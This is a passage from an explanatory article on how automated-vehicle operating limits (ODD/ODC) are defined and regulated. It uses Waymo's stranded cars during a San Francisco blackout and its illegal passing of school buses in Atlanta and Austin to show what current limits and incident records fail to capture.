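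GB/T 45312-2025 is a recommended standard, so manufacturers don't have to follow it. Another recommended standard, *GB/T 44721-2024 Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024), requires a clear ODC and permits activation only within it. TechNode reports that a mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4 will replace GB/T 44721-2024 on 1 July 2027.

The ODC may also gain legal force. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide that its author compiled with the help of language models and does not regard as authoritative, summarises a draft traffic law published in August 2026. Under the draft, manufacturers would have to prevent automated driving from being activated outside the ODC, disclose the ODC truthfully, and keep their advertising consistent with it.

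According to OpenODC, each manufacturer currently describes its cars' limits in its own format and terms, so regulators can't compare two cars directly and buyers may learn of a limit only after an incident.

### San Francisco without traffic lights

The United States doesn't require federal approval before a vehicle is sold. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA investigates defects and oversees recalls afterwards. States may also require permits. In 2021, California's motor vehicle department announced that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, could operate in parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties, on roads with speed limits up to 65 mph, in rain and light fog. Later permits enlarged the area. The department's 2021 public summary didn't mention traffic lights that have lost power.

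On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic signals across much of San Francisco. Some Waymo cars stopped at junctions and stayed there, adding to the congestion, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said a few days later that its cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. So the condition was within the design, and the cars could detect it. But they sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and so many requests arrived at once that the responses were delayed.

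Such a delay can grow quickly. Suppose 20 people can each answer two requests a minute, for a total of 40. They can handle 30 requests a minute with time to spare, but if a power cut produces 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait 15 minutes.

The cars may all have stayed within their ODDs. The relevant limit was the capacity of the remote staff, which depends on what the rest of the fleet is doing. The ISO taxonomy covers the communication link but not the number of remote staff. A manufacturer could declare such a limit under the Chinese category of "other necessary conditions".

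Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. It announced an update that would tell cars about a power cut so they could proceed more decisively, and promised better emergency plans. These measures changed the cars' behaviour and the information they receive, but did not change the ODD. Koopman, one of the critics, told Reuters that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can also handle an earthquake. His objection concerns the next emergency that affects many cars at once, which the update may not fit. Waymo's figure is evidence only of whether its cars can usually cross a dark junction.

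### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus, then drove around its front while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. Waymo said that the bus was partly blocking the driveway the car was leaving, and that the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's position.

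In Austin, the school district counted 19 cases that autumn in which Waymo cars illegally passed its buses. School buses are an ordinary part of traffic in both cities, and Waymo did not argue that they were outside its ODD. Stopping for them is a traffic rule, and European regulators likewise treat compliance with traffic rules as part of the driving task, not as a condition to recognise at the ODD boundary. Even a perfect monitor of the road, weather and light would not have flagged these cases.

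Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall in December that covered 3,067 vehicles. The recall concerned driving behaviour and did not narrow the ODD. The school district reported five cases in November, after Waymo had already made software changes, and asked the company to stop operating near schools while buses were loading and unloading. That would have been a temporary exclusion by place and time, which Waymo could have enforced with a map and a clock, without recognising buses. According to the district, Waymo declined.

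Waymo pointed out that nobody had been injured and that its cars have far fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers do. Both points can be true even if the cars handle stopped buses badly, because such encounters make up a tiny share of all driving. The district's remedy would have reduced the risk at once but meant losing service in those hours. Waymo's update would work everywhere, including at bus stops far from any school, but only if it corrected the fault. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, opened its own investigation in January 2026.

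### What the counts leave out

The Austin cases show that this kind of failure occurs and that it recurred after a first attempt to correct it. They don't give a failure rate, because the number of times Waymo cars met a stopped bus is missing. Nineteen failures would be a rate of about 1% in 2,000 encounters, but about 0.01% in 200,000. The count also depended on cameras on the district's buses. In a city without them, the same failures could leave no public record. For dark signals, Waymo gave the number of successes, 7,000, but not the number of cars that got stuck.

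Europe's recording rules would also miss some cases. The European Commission requires an ADS to log 17 kinds of occurrence, including requests to remote staff, collisions and minimal risk manoeuvres, so the stranded cars in San Francisco would have been recorded. An ODD exit is not one of the 17. A vehicle that detects an exit records the manoeuvre that follows, but if it misses the exit, it may record nothing. A car that steers around a stopped school bus without detecting the stop sign may also leave no record, because it has to keep a record of a completed lane change only if an emergency manoeuvre, a collision, an aborted lane change or a trigger of the crash recorder follows within 30 seconds.
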